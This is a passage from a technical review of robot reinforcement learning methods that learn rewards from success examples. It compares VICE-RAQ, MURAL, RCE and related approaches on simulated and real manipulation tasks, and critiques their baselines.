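The real-robot experiments include one hand-written reward, on the draping task. This reward increased as the gripper moved closer to a chosen end position. The policy received only the gripper's position, not camera images. It learned to move the gripper straight to the end position, but this didn't drape the cloth over the box, because no straight-line movement can.

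The robot moved straight to the target because that earned the most reward, and neither the reward nor the policy had any information about the cloth. Jangir, Alenyà and Torras (2019), in *Dynamic Cloth Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show in simulation how much a reward of this kind can miss. They ran scripted movements with fixed start and end points and varied the path between them. Success fell from 99% to 12% for folding a napkin sideways with a swing, and from 52% to 9% for laying a napkin on a table. A reward based on the gripper's final position would have been the same for successes and failures. The path made no difference for a simple diagonal fold, in which the gripper holds the corner that matters.

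The draping baseline shows that a reward has to measure the cloth, but not that VICE-RAQ would beat an engineered reward that measures it. Singh and colleagues changed the reward and removed the camera at the same time, so the baseline also can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Better rewards for cloth already existed. Matas, James and Davison (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to drape a towel over a small hanger. The reward was 100 if, after the gripper let go, all the towel's corners stayed at least 5 cm above the ground for 20 simulation steps, and 0 otherwise. Trained with the help of 20 demonstrations, the policy succeeded 77% of the time in simulation. On a real arm, without further training, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials. In seven of the 16 failures it never grasped the towel, a problem the Sawyer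 didn't face because it started with the cloth in its gripper. The policy succeeded in 14 of the 23 trials in which it did grasp the towel, or about 61%. This is still well below VICE-RAQ's ten out of ten, but the hanger policy had never practised on real cloth. The experiment shows that a programmer can describe draping in one rule about corners, but not which reward would do better on the same robot.

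To use the corner rule during real training, a program would have to find the corners in a camera image, which is difficult when the cloth hides them. A reward can measure other things instead. *Unfolding the Literature* (2024), a review of robotic cloth handling, lists a few projects that trained directly on real robots, one of which used a perception system to compute rewards automatically. For flattening cloth on a table, a common measure is coverage, the area the cloth covers as a share of its area when flat. *Disentangling perception and reasoning for improving data efficiency in learning cloth manipulation* (2026) computes coverage from overhead camera images by picking out the cloth's pixels by colour. *LaGarNet* (2025) describes an earlier reward that adds an estimate of smoothness to coverage, and proposes a simpler one that should in theory work on real garments as well as in simulation.

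A fair baseline for VICE-RAQ on the draping task would be a reward of this kind, adapted to a cloth hanging over a box. It would take an engineer some hours to write and would probably need adjusting for a cloth of another colour, while the classifier needed 80 photographs and answers to 50 questions. Singh and colleagues' claim that such rewards are extremely hard to write by hand is reasonable, but their one failed baseline is weak evidence for it.

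### Demonstrations and preferences

None of the 2019 experiments compares success examples with demonstrations. Singh and colleagues argue that demonstrations are a burden to collect, which is true of many tasks, but here the arm already held the cloth or the book when a trial began and needed only a short movement. A person could probably have guided it through 20 such movements in less time than the robot spent training. The cloth studies give some reason to expect that this would have worked well. Jangir and colleagues' learning algorithm did far worse on the two swinging tasks without demonstrations, and Matas and colleagues also started from 20 demonstrations. VICE-RAQ's learning to drape a cloth without any is impressive, but without a comparison it is unclear whether the user saved any work.

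Singh and colleagues compare their method with preference learning, in which a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give the preferred clip the higher total reward. They estimate that Christiano and colleagues' version needed about a thousand questions and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation and without images. Their own method needed at most 75 questions and tens of thousands of steps. They add that people find it hard to compare two clips early in training, when both may be equally bad.

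Several differences contribute to this large gap. VICE-RAQ's count of questions leaves out the 80 photographs, which bring its total to 105 to 155 labels. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks used 700 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour at 3 to 5 seconds each. Their tasks also included a backflip, which a photograph of the final state can't show because the robot ends up standing as it began.

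The difference in steps probably has more to do with the learning algorithm than with the feedback. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for their robot tasks, which belongs to the same on-policy family that made the 2018 version of VICE so slow. When later researchers combined preferences with soft actor-critic, the step counts fell sharply. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in 600,000 steps with about 1,000 preferences, collecting 50 every 30,000 steps. The number of questions was about the same as in 2017. A program with access to the true reward answered them, which is common in this research because human answers remain expensive. *SPEAR* (2026) still describes collecting them as costly and slow. For a task that a person can photograph when it is done, answering a few dozen questions about single images is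 therefore still much less work than making a thousand comparisons.

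## When success is rarely reached by chance: the 2021 MURAL experiments

*Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (Robohub, 2021), the MURAL team's plain-language account, says that classifier rewards had until then succeeded mostly on short, simple tasks like those of the 2019 real-robot experiments. A robot that has to get through a maze, or find, grasp and lift a ball, may never come near a success by chance. Asking a person whether the robot has succeeded doesn't help either, because every answer would be "no". Li and colleagues designed MURAL for this situation.

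### A reward with no slope

In the paper's example, a point starts in the top left corner of a zigzag maze and the success examples lie in the bottom right. Early in training, the visited states are so far from the examples that a closely fitted classifier scores them all at almost 0, so the scores don't distinguish steps toward the goal from steps away from it. VICE's retraining doesn't help, because it adds each newly visited state to the negative examples, which lowers that state's score too.

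The logarithm in VICE's reward magnifies the differences between these tiny scores, but the differences need not point toward the goal.

Smoothing the classifier, whether with mixup, early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large network weights), produces the false slope that leaves VICE stuck against the wall nearest the goal. Removing that slope would require the classifier's output to change abruptly at the wall, which smoothing prevents.

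Another remedy is to give the robot a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. This makes it explore, but an ordinary novelty bonus ignores the task, so the robot gets as much reward for entering a corridor that leads away from the goal as for entering one that leads toward it.

### Refitting the classifier with both labels

MURAL replaces the classifier's ordinary output with a calculation called conditional normalized maximum likelihood. To compute the reward for a state s, it takes these steps:

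1. Assemble a data set with equal numbers of success examples, labelled "success", and states from the robot's experience, labelled "failure".
2. Add s to the data with the label "success", refit the classifier, and record p₁, the probability of success that the refitted classifier gives s.
3. Remove that label, add s with the label "failure" instead, refit, and record p₀, the probability of failure that this classifier gives s.
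4. Set the reward to r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If the data contain nothing similar to s, the classifier can fit either label easily, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If the data contain many failures at s, one extra "success" label hardly changes the fit, so p₁ is small.

The reward can be calculated exactly when the classifier is a table with a separate entry for each state. Suppose the robot has visited a state 98 times and the state doesn't appear among the success examples. Adding one "success" label makes 1 success in 99 observations, so p₁ = 1/99. Adding a "failure" label instead makes 99 failures in 99, so p₀ = 1. The reward is (1/99) / (1/99 + 1) = 0.01.

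| State | p₁ | p₀ | MURAL reward | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited, not in the examples | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no data |
| Visited once, not in the examples | 1/2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Visited 98 times, not in the examples | 1/99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Never visited, 3 times in the examples | 1 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the reward for a state is (G + 1) / (N + G + 2), where N is the number of times the policy has visited the state and G is the number of times it appears among the success examples. For a state that is not among the examples, this is 1 / (N + 2), a novelty bonus that shrinks with each visit. An ordinary classifier gives such a state a reward of 0 whether the policy has visited it once or 98 times.

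A table treats each state separately, but a neural network generalizes between similar states, so the success examples can guide the policy toward unvisited states that resemble them. For such a state, the network easily fits the label "success", so p₁ is near 1, but it fits "failure" less well because similar states carry the opposite label. If p₀ is 0.4, the reward is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for an unvisited state that resembles nothing in the data. The dead end behind the wall also gets a high reward at first, but as the policy keeps visiting it, failures accumulate there and its reward falls below that of the unexplored corridor.

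Li and colleagues tested the two effects separately by dividing the zigzag maze into a 16 × 16 grid and shuffling the coordinates, so that neighbouring states no longer had similar coordinates. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, which shows that the novelty effect works without any useful similarity between states. VICE did not solve the shuffled maze. MURAL did better in the unshuffled maze, where similarity between states could also guide it.

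### Making the refits affordable

Scoring one maze state with two full refits took about 15 seconds on the graphics card Li and colleagues used. Each round of training collects 1,000 steps, so scoring them all would take more than four hours. A single training run would take over a month, according to Robohub.

MURAL reduces this computation with meta-learning, which trains a model so that it can adapt quickly to new data. The model learns starting weights from which one small update, made after adding a labelled state, gives nearly the same result as a full refit. In each round, the algorithm samples visited states, pairs each with both labels, and adjusts the starting weights until the one-step update works well for these pairs. When Li and colleagues used the one-step update without meta-learning, the policy did much worse.

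| Time per 1,000 steps | Ordinary classifier | MURAL | Full refits (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mazes | 24 s | 39 s | 4 h 14 min |
| Arm, lifting a ball | 20 s | 41 s | 5 h 45 min |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 37 s | 74 s | 4 h 47 min |
| Multi-fingered hand | 48 s | 70 s | 4 h 53 min |

Across all tasks, MURAL added between 16 and 37 seconds per 1,000 steps, which is 1.5 to 2 times the computing time of an ordinary classifier. On a real arm that takes 70 steps a minute, 1,000 steps last about 14 minutes, so the extra time would hardly matter. However, these timings are for classifiers that take short lists of coordinates as input, and one that works from camera images would need a larger network and more time.

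The approximation also needs a distance parameter, which full refits don't need. When the algorithm updates the classifier for a state, it gives nearby data points more weight, and this parameter controls how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Li and colleagues tuned it for each task, to values from 0.25 for the door to 1 for the four-legged robot. To choose the best value, a user needs to know which training runs succeeded. A simulator can check this automatically, but on a real robot a person would have to do it.

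### Seven simulated tasks

Each task started with 150 success examples, and each method ran with five seeds. The policies received positions and joint angles. Three arm tasks came from the 2019 experiments, which used images instead.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Error allowed for success |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag maze | move a point along an S-shaped corridor | 0.5, measured along the corridor |
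| Spiral maze | move a point through a spiral corridor | 0.5, measured along the corridor |
| Arm, pushing | push a puck to a fixed spot | 0.05 |
| Arm, lifting | pick up a ball from a random place and raise it | 0.06 |
| Arm, door | open a door to 45 degrees | about 2 degrees |
| Four-legged robot | walk from one end of a maze to the other | 5, measured along the corridor |
| Multi-fingered hand | move an object to a new place on a table | 0.06 |

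Li and colleagues compared MURAL with VICE, with a sparse reward, and with a dense reward based on straight-line distance. They also gave VICE a novelty bonus, using exact visit counts in the point mazes and random network distillation, which measures novelty by how badly one network predicts another's output, in the manipulation tasks. Another baseline, dynamical distance learning, received the true goal state and learned to estimate how many steps away it was.

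MURAL solved all seven tasks and did better than the other exploration and goal-reaching methods on each. The paper shows success rates as learning curves and has no table of final figures or run lengths. A month of computing at the full-refit speed would cover at least 170,000 steps, which would take about 40 hours on an arm moving at 70 steps a minute.

The most informative comparison is with VICE plus the exact count bonus, since MURAL reduces to a count bonus when states don't resemble each other. MURAL's lead over this baseline must so come from how its network generalises from the success examples. An ablation supports this. Performance was poor when Li and colleagues removed the success examples from MURAL's calculation and added the resulting novelty bonus to an ordinary classifier's reward. By the end of training, MURAL had covered only about 70% of the state space, mostly avoiding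 the parts that didn't lead toward the examples.

The comparison with VICE looks fair because Li and colleagues tuned VICE's smoothing and the frequency of its classifier updates separately for each task. They also found that several of the other methods seemed to improve when scored by distance to the goal, even though their success rates showed they were stuck. Reporting only distance would have made those methods look better than they were.

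In an extra test in a two-sided maze, the novelty bonus also helped MURAL find rewards that the success examples didn't cover. The user supplied five success examples at the far left end, but five places on the right, closer to the start, also gave a reward. MURAL headed left at first but kept exploring both sides, found the nearer rewards and switched to them, while VICE went left and got stuck.

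### The dense reward it beat

Li and colleagues report that MURAL generally outperformed the straight-line distance reward in speed and final performance. This is the best evidence so far that success examples can replace a dense reward on tasks where exploration is hard. But this dense reward was weak, and they acknowledge that more domain knowledge would probably improve it.

In the mazes, straight-line distance has the same fault as a smoothed classifier. Li and colleagues scored the results by distance along the corridors, so they could also have trained a policy on that measure, which would have been a much harder reward to beat. For lifting a ball, a programmer would normally add reward terms for reaching and grasping. The experiments therefore show that 150 examples can do better than a dense reward that takes a minute to write, but not how they compare with one that an engineer has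 spent an afternoon on.

MURAL also relied on more than success examples. On the hand task, its classifier received only the object's position, without the joint angles of the hand and arm, so a person had to decide which part of the scene mattered. Li and colleagues gave VICE the same information, so the comparison between the two is still fair. On a real robot, though, someone would also have to install equipment to measure the object's position, and photographs are supposed to make such equipment unnecessary.

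All the experiments were in simulation. Li and colleagues published code for six of the seven tasks but had to leave out the private hand environment, so other researchers can't easily check the result on the most complex robot.

### After MURAL

*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) is the closest follow-up. Cho and colleagues kept MURAL's classifier but used it to choose practice goals at the edge of the region the robot had already explored. The classifier sometimes wrongly marked states near the starting point as unfamiliar, which they attribute to numerical errors. With the same errors, a MURAL policy would earn a bonus for staying where it began. They corrected this by also favouring goals that took many steps to reach from the start, and training made poor progress without the correction.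 Their method beat seven others on six simulated tasks with five seeds, but MURAL wasn't one of them, so the study neither repeats the 2021 result nor directly improves on it. They also name the computing time of the meta-learned classifier as an unsolved problem.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that a robot can explore well without any explicit bonus. Their algorithm learns which states tend to follow which, and the policy aims for the same difficult goal in every attempt. It learned to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins, insert a peg and get through a spiral maze. Random actions produced no success on any of the three arm tasks in 75 million steps. The algorithm first succeeded after 3,197 attempts with the box (roughly 400,000 steps) and 15,895 with the peg (roughly 2 million steps). Liu and colleagues don't know why it explores so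 well, and they didn't compare it with MURAL.

Experiments from 2026 support the criticism of bonuses that ignore the task. In *SLOPE* (2026), novelty and uncertainty bonuses helped a simulated arm pick up and place an object but made it worse at inserting a peg, where only a narrow range of movements works. *ContactExplorer* (2026) reports that a bonus for unfamiliar distances between hand and object did no better than the task reward alone, because a hand can earn it without touching anything. A bonus for new kinds of contact worked much better. Its designers had to know that contact matters, whereas MURAL is meant to get this kind of guidance from the examples.

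Current systems still face the problem that MURAL addresses. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and adds a separate exploration reward because few early attempts are worth judging. *PAKT* (2026) trains a real arm on assembly tasks with a classifier reward of 1 when the success probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A state with probability 0.8 therefore gets the same reward as one with 0.01, and the arm relies on a person who guides it by hand. Auxiliary tasks such as reaching and grasping can also bring a robot close to its first success.

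## Two hundred examples against imitation methods: the 2021 RCE experiments

VICE and MURAL first train a classifier to turn the success examples into a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which actions lead to that reward. In 2021 Eysenbach and colleagues merged these two stages in a method called recursive classification of examples (RCE). RCE trains one classifier to estimate how likely the robot is to complete the task later, and the policy picks the actions with the highest estimates. With 200 success examples per task, RCE did better than five earlier methods on all seven tasks in the main experiment.

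### A classifier of future success

VICE's classifier scores the present state. RCE's classifier, C(s, a), scores what is likely to follow from state s and action a. If training were perfect, its output would satisfy

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = probability of future success

Early successes count for more than late ones. Success Δ steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^Δ, and the weights add up to 1. If a policy has completed the task and keeps it completed, its success probability is therefore 1 and C is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps short of lasting success has a probability of about 0.90 and a C of 0.47. At 100 steps short, the probability is 0.37 and C is 0.27.

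Training this classifier would be easy if somebody had marked which recorded actions eventually led to success. Nobody has, so RCE builds the labels itself. A success example counts as a success by definition, and a step that leads to a promising state counts as promising. Each update has five parts:

1. Draw some success examples and let the current policy choose an action for each.
2. Train C toward 1 on these pairs.
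3. Draw recorded steps from the replay buffer, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
4. Let the current policy choose an action a′ for s′, and compute w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)), the estimated probability of success from the next state onward.
5. Train C(s, a) toward the label γw / (1 + γw).

The policy then shifts toward actions with a higher C. Written as one loss, with s* for a success example and a* for the action chosen for it, the classifier minimises

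(1 − γ) · CE(C(s*, a*), 1) + (1 + γw) · CE(C(s, a), γw / (1 + γw))

CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability. If C is 0.2 at the next state, w is 0.25 and the label for the current state is 0.198. This label converts back into a probability of 0.2475, which is 99% of 0.25. The estimate therefore shrinks by 1% with each step away from success, and over many updates it spreads backward along routes the robot has taken.

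This is an advantage over scoring states by resemblance. A well-trained RCE classifier gives a book pressed against the front of the shelf a high score only if the policy usually gets it from there into a slot. But until the robot has recorded routes that end in success, the high scores come only from the examples, and the network extends them to similar states much as VICE does. RCE has no exploration bonus. Neither the RCE team nor the MURAL team tested its method against the other's.

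Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if the classifier C is a table with one entry per state and action, RCE behaves like value iteration, a standard algorithm known to converge, with the reward (1 − γ) · p(success | s). This reward is implicit, so nobody has to compute it. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and they report that their trained classifiers led to good policies but gave badly calibrated probabilities.

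Dropping the separate reward model also removes some settings that a user would otherwise have to tune. Eysenbach mentions how often to update the model and how to regularise it. The team tried mixup, noise and several other smoothing methods on RCE's classifier, found mostly small gains and left them all out.

### What the examples leave open

Success examples alone can't determine p(success | s), the reward in that proof. By Bayes' rule,

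p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) / p_U(s) × p_U(success)

The subscript U stands for the user who collected the examples. The examples are samples from p_U(s | success), how often state s appears among the successes. The factor p_U(success) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The missing quantity is p_U(s), how often the user was in state s, including the times when the task wasn't done. If a person succeeds ten times with each of two ways of doing a task, both ways produce the same number of examples, even if one took ten attempts and the other a hundred.

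RCE fills the gap by assuming that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's recorded experience. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that VICE relies on the same assumption without stating it. In the earlier VICE example, a state made up 30% of the examples and 10% of the robot's visits, and the classifier's output of 0.75 reflects that 3-to-1 ratio.

The assumption fails when the person and the robot have different bodies. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly handles the shelves near the ground. Suppose 80% of the examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, only because the person uses them in those proportions. Dividing each share by how often the person uses that shelf gives 1 for both, so they are equally good. If the robot's experience has the high shelf 10% of the time and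 the low one 90%, dividing by those frequencies instead gives 8 for the high shelf and 0.22 for the low one. The robot then gets 36 times as much reward for the high shelf, which may be much harder for it to reach.

Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable p_U(s). That choice gives little credit to successes the policy already reaches often and more to those it neglects, so repeating the easiest success no longer pays. They prove that this amounts to minimising the squared Hellinger distance,

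H² = Σ (√p(s) − √q(s))²

where p(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s and q(s) is the state's share of the success examples. In the shelf example, H² is 1.11 for a robot that uses only the low shelf, 0.21 for one that uses only the high shelf, 0.10 for one that uses both equally and 0 for one that matches the person's 80/20 split. A policy trained this way keeps working if some examples later turn out to be wrong, because it doesn't depend on any single one. But it also copies the person's habit, which was never part of the task.

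The experiments don't optimise this objective directly, but Eysenbach and colleagues argue that ordinary RCE comes close to it when the robot keeps collecting new experience, because a success state that the policy visits often becomes common in the buffer and its score falls. In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, RCE went straight to the nearer group when it learned from a fixed set of experience, but visited both when it kept collecting. They acknowledge that the supporting theorem is weak. It shows that the robust policy is a stable endpoint under a strong assumption, but not that training reaches it. Visiting both groups isn't always useful, since a person who wants a mug on any coaster gains nothing if the robot moves it from one coaster to another.

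*Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption in a later method. It states that anyone who collects success examples is implicitly writing a reward function, in which a state that appears twice as often gets twice the reward. A user who takes forty photographs of one coaster and ten of another has therefore expressed a preference for the first, perhaps without meaning to.

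### Five methods made for other data

Four of the five methods in the comparison learn a reward model, and all of them were designed for data other than a set of finished states.

- **AIRL** is the 2017 inverse reinforcement learning method that gave VICE its classifier. Fu and colleagues train a discriminator to separate an expert's behaviour from the policy's and use its output as the reward. Given success examples instead of demonstrations, it is the same algorithm as VICE, so the 2021 charts label it VICE.
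- **DAC** trains this kind of discriminator on stored experience. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that this cut the number of environment steps by an average factor of 10.
- **SQIL** has no reward model. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, give every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every new step a reward of 0. With success examples, the 1 goes to the example states.
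- **ORIL** trains a reward model to separate demonstrations from unlabelled recordings, scores all the recordings with it and then learns a policy from them without further practice, as Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) describe in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*.
- **PURL** treats the robot's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that labelling everything as failure pushes the discriminator toward irrelevant details once the robot starts to succeed.

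SQIL has the problem that Xu and Denil describe, since the robot's own successes also get a reward of 0. Reddy and colleagues limit the effect by filling half of every training batch with demonstrations, which keeps the average reward for expert-like behaviour at 0.5 or more.

Eysenbach and colleagues gave all five methods only the 200 success examples, so the main result doesn't compare examples with demonstrations.

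Some settings may also have hurt the baselines' results. PURL and the 2021 version of ORIL need an estimate of the share of successes in the robot's experience. Eysenbach and colleagues followed the original papers and set it to 0.5 for both, which is far too high for a robot that has never picked up the hammer. DAC ran with a feature that learns a separate reward for the state after an episode ends. Ablett and colleagues later left that feature out of all their methods because it caused major problems in tasks where episodes end only when time runs out. The 2021 arm tasks had a fixed length of 151 steps, so the same problem may have affected DAC there.

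### Seven tasks

Five of the tasks use a simulated Sawyer arm from the Meta-World benchmark, and two use a simulated multi-fingered hand. The policies received positions as numbers, not images. Each method ran with five seeds.

| Task | What the 200 examples show | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | drawer open by a random amount, gripper on the handle | distance the drawer moved |
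| Push a puck | puck somewhere in a 10 cm square, gripper touching it | distance the puck moved toward the goal |
| Lift a puck | puck at a height of 8 to 12 cm, inside the gripper | puck's height at the last step |
| Close a box | lid on the box, gripper around the lid's handle | horizontal distance the lid moved toward the box |
| Move an object between bins | object in the target bin, inside the gripper | horizontal distance the object moved toward that bin |
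| Open a door (hand) | states from the last 50 of each recorded demonstration | the benchmark's own reward |
| Hammer a nail (hand) | states from the last 50 of each recorded demonstration | the benchmark's own reward |

RCE had the highest return on all seven tasks. On hammering and on moving an object between bins, it was the only method to make any progress. SQIL, the next best method, made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE and ended with a lower return. All the methods could solve a simple reaching task, which makes an outright programming error in the baselines less likely.

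The gap between some progress and none on a hard task is too large to be chance across five seeds. But one weakness of the comparison is that Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE a special setting for the bin task. Their code trains two classifiers and normally uses the lower of the two estimates, a common way to avoid overestimating. On this task the estimates were too low, so they used the higher one instead, which improved results substantially. They mention no comparable adjustment for the baselines, so one of RCE's two most striking wins depended partly on extra tuning.

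The SQIL result is also less certain because SQIL came out ahead on average in later reruns. The ranking of methods also changes with the setting. SQIL was ahead of ORIL in the 2021 experiment, but in Żołna and colleagues' own tests, which used demonstrations and a fixed set of recordings, ORIL scored 214 on a block-sliding task, while a SQIL-like rule of fixed rewards scored 58.

Most of the scores measure movement, so readers can't tell from a higher curve how often the robot closed the box. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the hardest tasks that RCE or any baseline could learn. This is a reasonable way to tell methods apart, but it means the seven tasks exclude any on which every method failed.

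The experiment also has no engineered reward as a baseline, although every task came with one. Eysenbach presents the hammer task as a case where a few examples replace a complex formula, but the team never trained a policy on that formula. The results show that RCE can learn to hammer without the formula, but not how it compares in steps or reliability with a policy that uses it.

### What the gripper adds

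In the examples for all five arm tasks, the gripper is already on the object. If a person shut a box and photographed it, the picture would normally show a closed box and an idle robot. The examples in the experiment also show where the gripper belongs at the end of the task, and for most objects it has to go there anyway to do the task. Part of the state therefore matches the examples as soon as the gripper reaches the object, before the object has moved. This may encourage the robot to reach and grasp first, as the reaching term in a dense reward does.

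The team did not measure how much this helps, which would only have required moving the gripper away in the examples. One of their image tasks, clearing an object off a table, provides some indirect evidence. They put the gripper in a random position in the examples, which therefore gave no hint about grasping, and RCE still made progress.

On a real robot, examples with the gripper in place take more work than photographs, because someone has to move the arm to the object for each one. The hand tasks took even more work, because a person had to guide the hand through the whole task many times to record the demonstrations. Someone who has those recordings could use all of them.

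### How many examples, and from where

Eysenbach and colleagues also reran RCE with fewer examples. It performed about as well with 100 examples on a reaching task, 20 on pushing and 1 on opening the drawer. The 2018 VICE experiments used far more examples, though two of their three tasks used images.

The number of success examples a new task needs is hard to predict. Reaching is the easiest of the three tasks but needed the most examples, and the team doesn't explain why. The chart shows averages over five seeds but not the spread, and there is no such test for hammering or the bin task. Two hundred examples are a safe starting point only for tasks like these. The team also found that RCE did better than an adapted goal-reaching method on pushing.

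In the 2021 experiment that came closest to using demonstrations, Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states drawn at random from whole expert trajectories. Both RCE and SQIL then did worse, even though SQIL was designed for demonstrations.

This is probably because both methods treat every state in the set as a finished task. Suppose that in a 200-step recording of hammering, the nail is in the board for the last 50 steps. Three quarters of the randomly drawn states then show the task unfinished, such as the hand approaching the hammer, and RCE trains its classifier toward 1 on all of them. The policy can score well by staying near an early state. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that SQIL, though designed for imitation, may be solving a version of example-based control.

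This is a useful warning against adding intermediate states to a set of success examples. It is weak evidence against demonstrations, because the test used only their states and left out their actions and the order of events. Reddy and colleagues' original SQIL rewards the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state, which gives the policy far more guidance than the state alone. A fair test would have given each imitation method complete demonstrations, compared its results with RCE's, and counted the human work each required.

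Other changes had less effect on RCE:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One-step instead of ten-step learning targets | much worse on pushing and the drawer, slightly worse on reaching |
| A fresh set of examples every 100,000 training steps | no difference |
| Starting states as additional known failures | about the same on hammering, worse on the door |
| Discount factor γ between 0.95 and 0.998 | no difference |
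| Discount factor γ of 0.9 or 0.999 | worse |

RCE does worse with one-step targets because information about success then moves back only one step per update, and an episode on the arm tasks has 151 steps. RCE normally averages a one-step and a ten-step label, so the information travels much faster. The fresh examples probably made no difference because they were more of the same kind that the robot already had, unlike the successes that people confirmed for VICE-RAQ.

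### Images

The team also tried three tasks in which the policy received images. In two of them, the arm had to reach a red object whose position or size changed between episodes. RCE learned both faster than the other methods. Because the robot can't change the object's size, its policy had to work on scenes that differed from every example image. In the third task, clearing an object off the table, only RCE made progress.

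RCE and all the baselines failed on image versions of the harder tasks in the table. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that off-policy reinforcement learning has trouble estimating long-term value from high-dimensional inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because VICE-RAQ learned off-policy from images in 2019, in simulation and on a real robot.

The two projects differed in several ways that might explain the contrast. VICE-RAQ received answers to its queries during training, and its classifier used mixup. The 2021 team used an image encoder with random, untrained weights for every method, because in early tests this worked at least as well as training the encoder. Random features may be enough to find a red object but may miss small details, such as whether a gripper has closed around a handle. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the contrast.

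Hatch and colleagues later made more progress with images. They first train a model on stored recordings to judge which states tend to follow a given state and action, then score an action by how likely it is to lead to any of the success examples. Because the model learns from all the recordings, the method doesn't need the examples to train a reward classifier. On a simulated pushing task with images, one success example worked as well as 200, while ORIL got worse as the number of examples fell. When the gripper hid the block from the camera during the push, their method succeeded 51.9% of the time and ORIL 33.9%.

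The method needs few success examples but many recorded attempts. The pushing task used about 31,000 attempts recorded from a partly trained robot, and 45% to 50% of the attempts in such recordings were successful. In three further tests, only 8% to 12% were successful, and the method still matched or beat methods that learn a reward. Even then, some other system had to succeed thousands of times before the example-based method could start. These experiments therefore leave out the search for a first success, which is the hardest part of learning from examples alone.

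## One goal image or many successes: what the comparisons show

A photograph of a mug on a coaster records where the mug stands, but it records the angle of the handle, the position of the robot's arm and the shadow of the lamp just as precisely, and nothing in the image marks the mug's position as the part that matters. Fifty photographs of the finished task can contain that information. If the handle points a different way in each photograph but the mug is always on the coaster, the handle's angle can't be part of the task, while the mug's place on the coaster probably is. The inference depends on variety in the set, because a lamp that was on in every photograph would also look like part of the task.

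Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning specifies each task with a single goal state g. Its policy, π(a | s, g), receives g along with the current state s, so one network can pursue many goals. Training raises the probability that the robot will be at g later in the episode. A common method, hindsight experience replay (HER), also learns from failures. If the robot aimed for one place and ended up in another, HER stores the attempt a second time as a success at reaching the second place.

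### Two slots, and objects that change size

Singh and colleagues chose their bookshelf task to show what a single goal leaves out. The trained arm put the book in one slot when it started on the right and in another when it started on the left. It usually chose the nearest slot because a shorter trip earns the classifier's high reward sooner.

The paper supports its claim that a goal image would tie the arm to one slot with pictures of two trials. It gives no count to back up the word "usually", and the arm was never trained on a goal image, because all the learned-reward baselines on the real arm used classifiers. The full method succeeded in ten out of ten trials, but the success rate couldn't have shown the difference, since a robot that always uses the left slot would also shelve the book every time. That robot would only travel farther, or fail if somebody had filled the left slot since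 the photograph was taken. A test with the photographed slot already full could have shown the difference, and would have needed only one extra book.

Eysenbach and colleagues came closer to such a test in simulation, with the red object. Its radius varied between 5 and 10 cm from episode to episode, so the arm could not reproduce any example image exactly. RCE learned the task, and the other methods also made progress with the same success examples, but more slowly. The result is therefore evidence for the set of examples more than for RCE. But this experiment had no goal-image method either, and one might also have learned the task. The reachable scene that looks most like the goal image is probably the one with the gripper at the object, whatever the object's size.

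*Replacing Rewards with Examples* compares RCE with only one goal-reaching method, C-learning, which estimates the probability that the robot will reach a given goal state in the future. On the pushing task, a version of C-learning modified to accept success examples achieved a return of about 0.07, against 0.2 for RCE.

This is weak evidence. It covers one task, and the modified method was an early prototype that the team dropped in favour of RCE. They don't describe the modification, so a reader can't tell whether a better one was available, and they don't report the spread across seeds. Because the modified method also used success examples, the experiment compares two ways of using a set of them and doesn't test a single goal.

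The team's tests of RCE with fewer examples are more useful here because they kept the algorithm fixed. One example was enough for opening the drawer, although the full set showed the drawer open by many different amounts. But the score was the distance the drawer moved, so a policy would score well even if it always opened the drawer to the one position in its example.

### Fitting a distribution to the successes

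The idea that variation shows what doesn't matter can be written as a formula. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, fit a probability distribution to 30 to 50 success examples and reward the robot for reaching states that are likely under it. With a Gaussian distribution the reward is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ is the average of the examples and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose a red block's position has a standard deviation of 1 unit across the examples, and a second block's has a standard deviation of 4. If both are 2 units from their averages, the red block lowers the reward by 2 and the second block by only 0.125. The method also sets entries of Σ⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 to zero. The second block's entry is 1/16, so its position has no effect on the reward.

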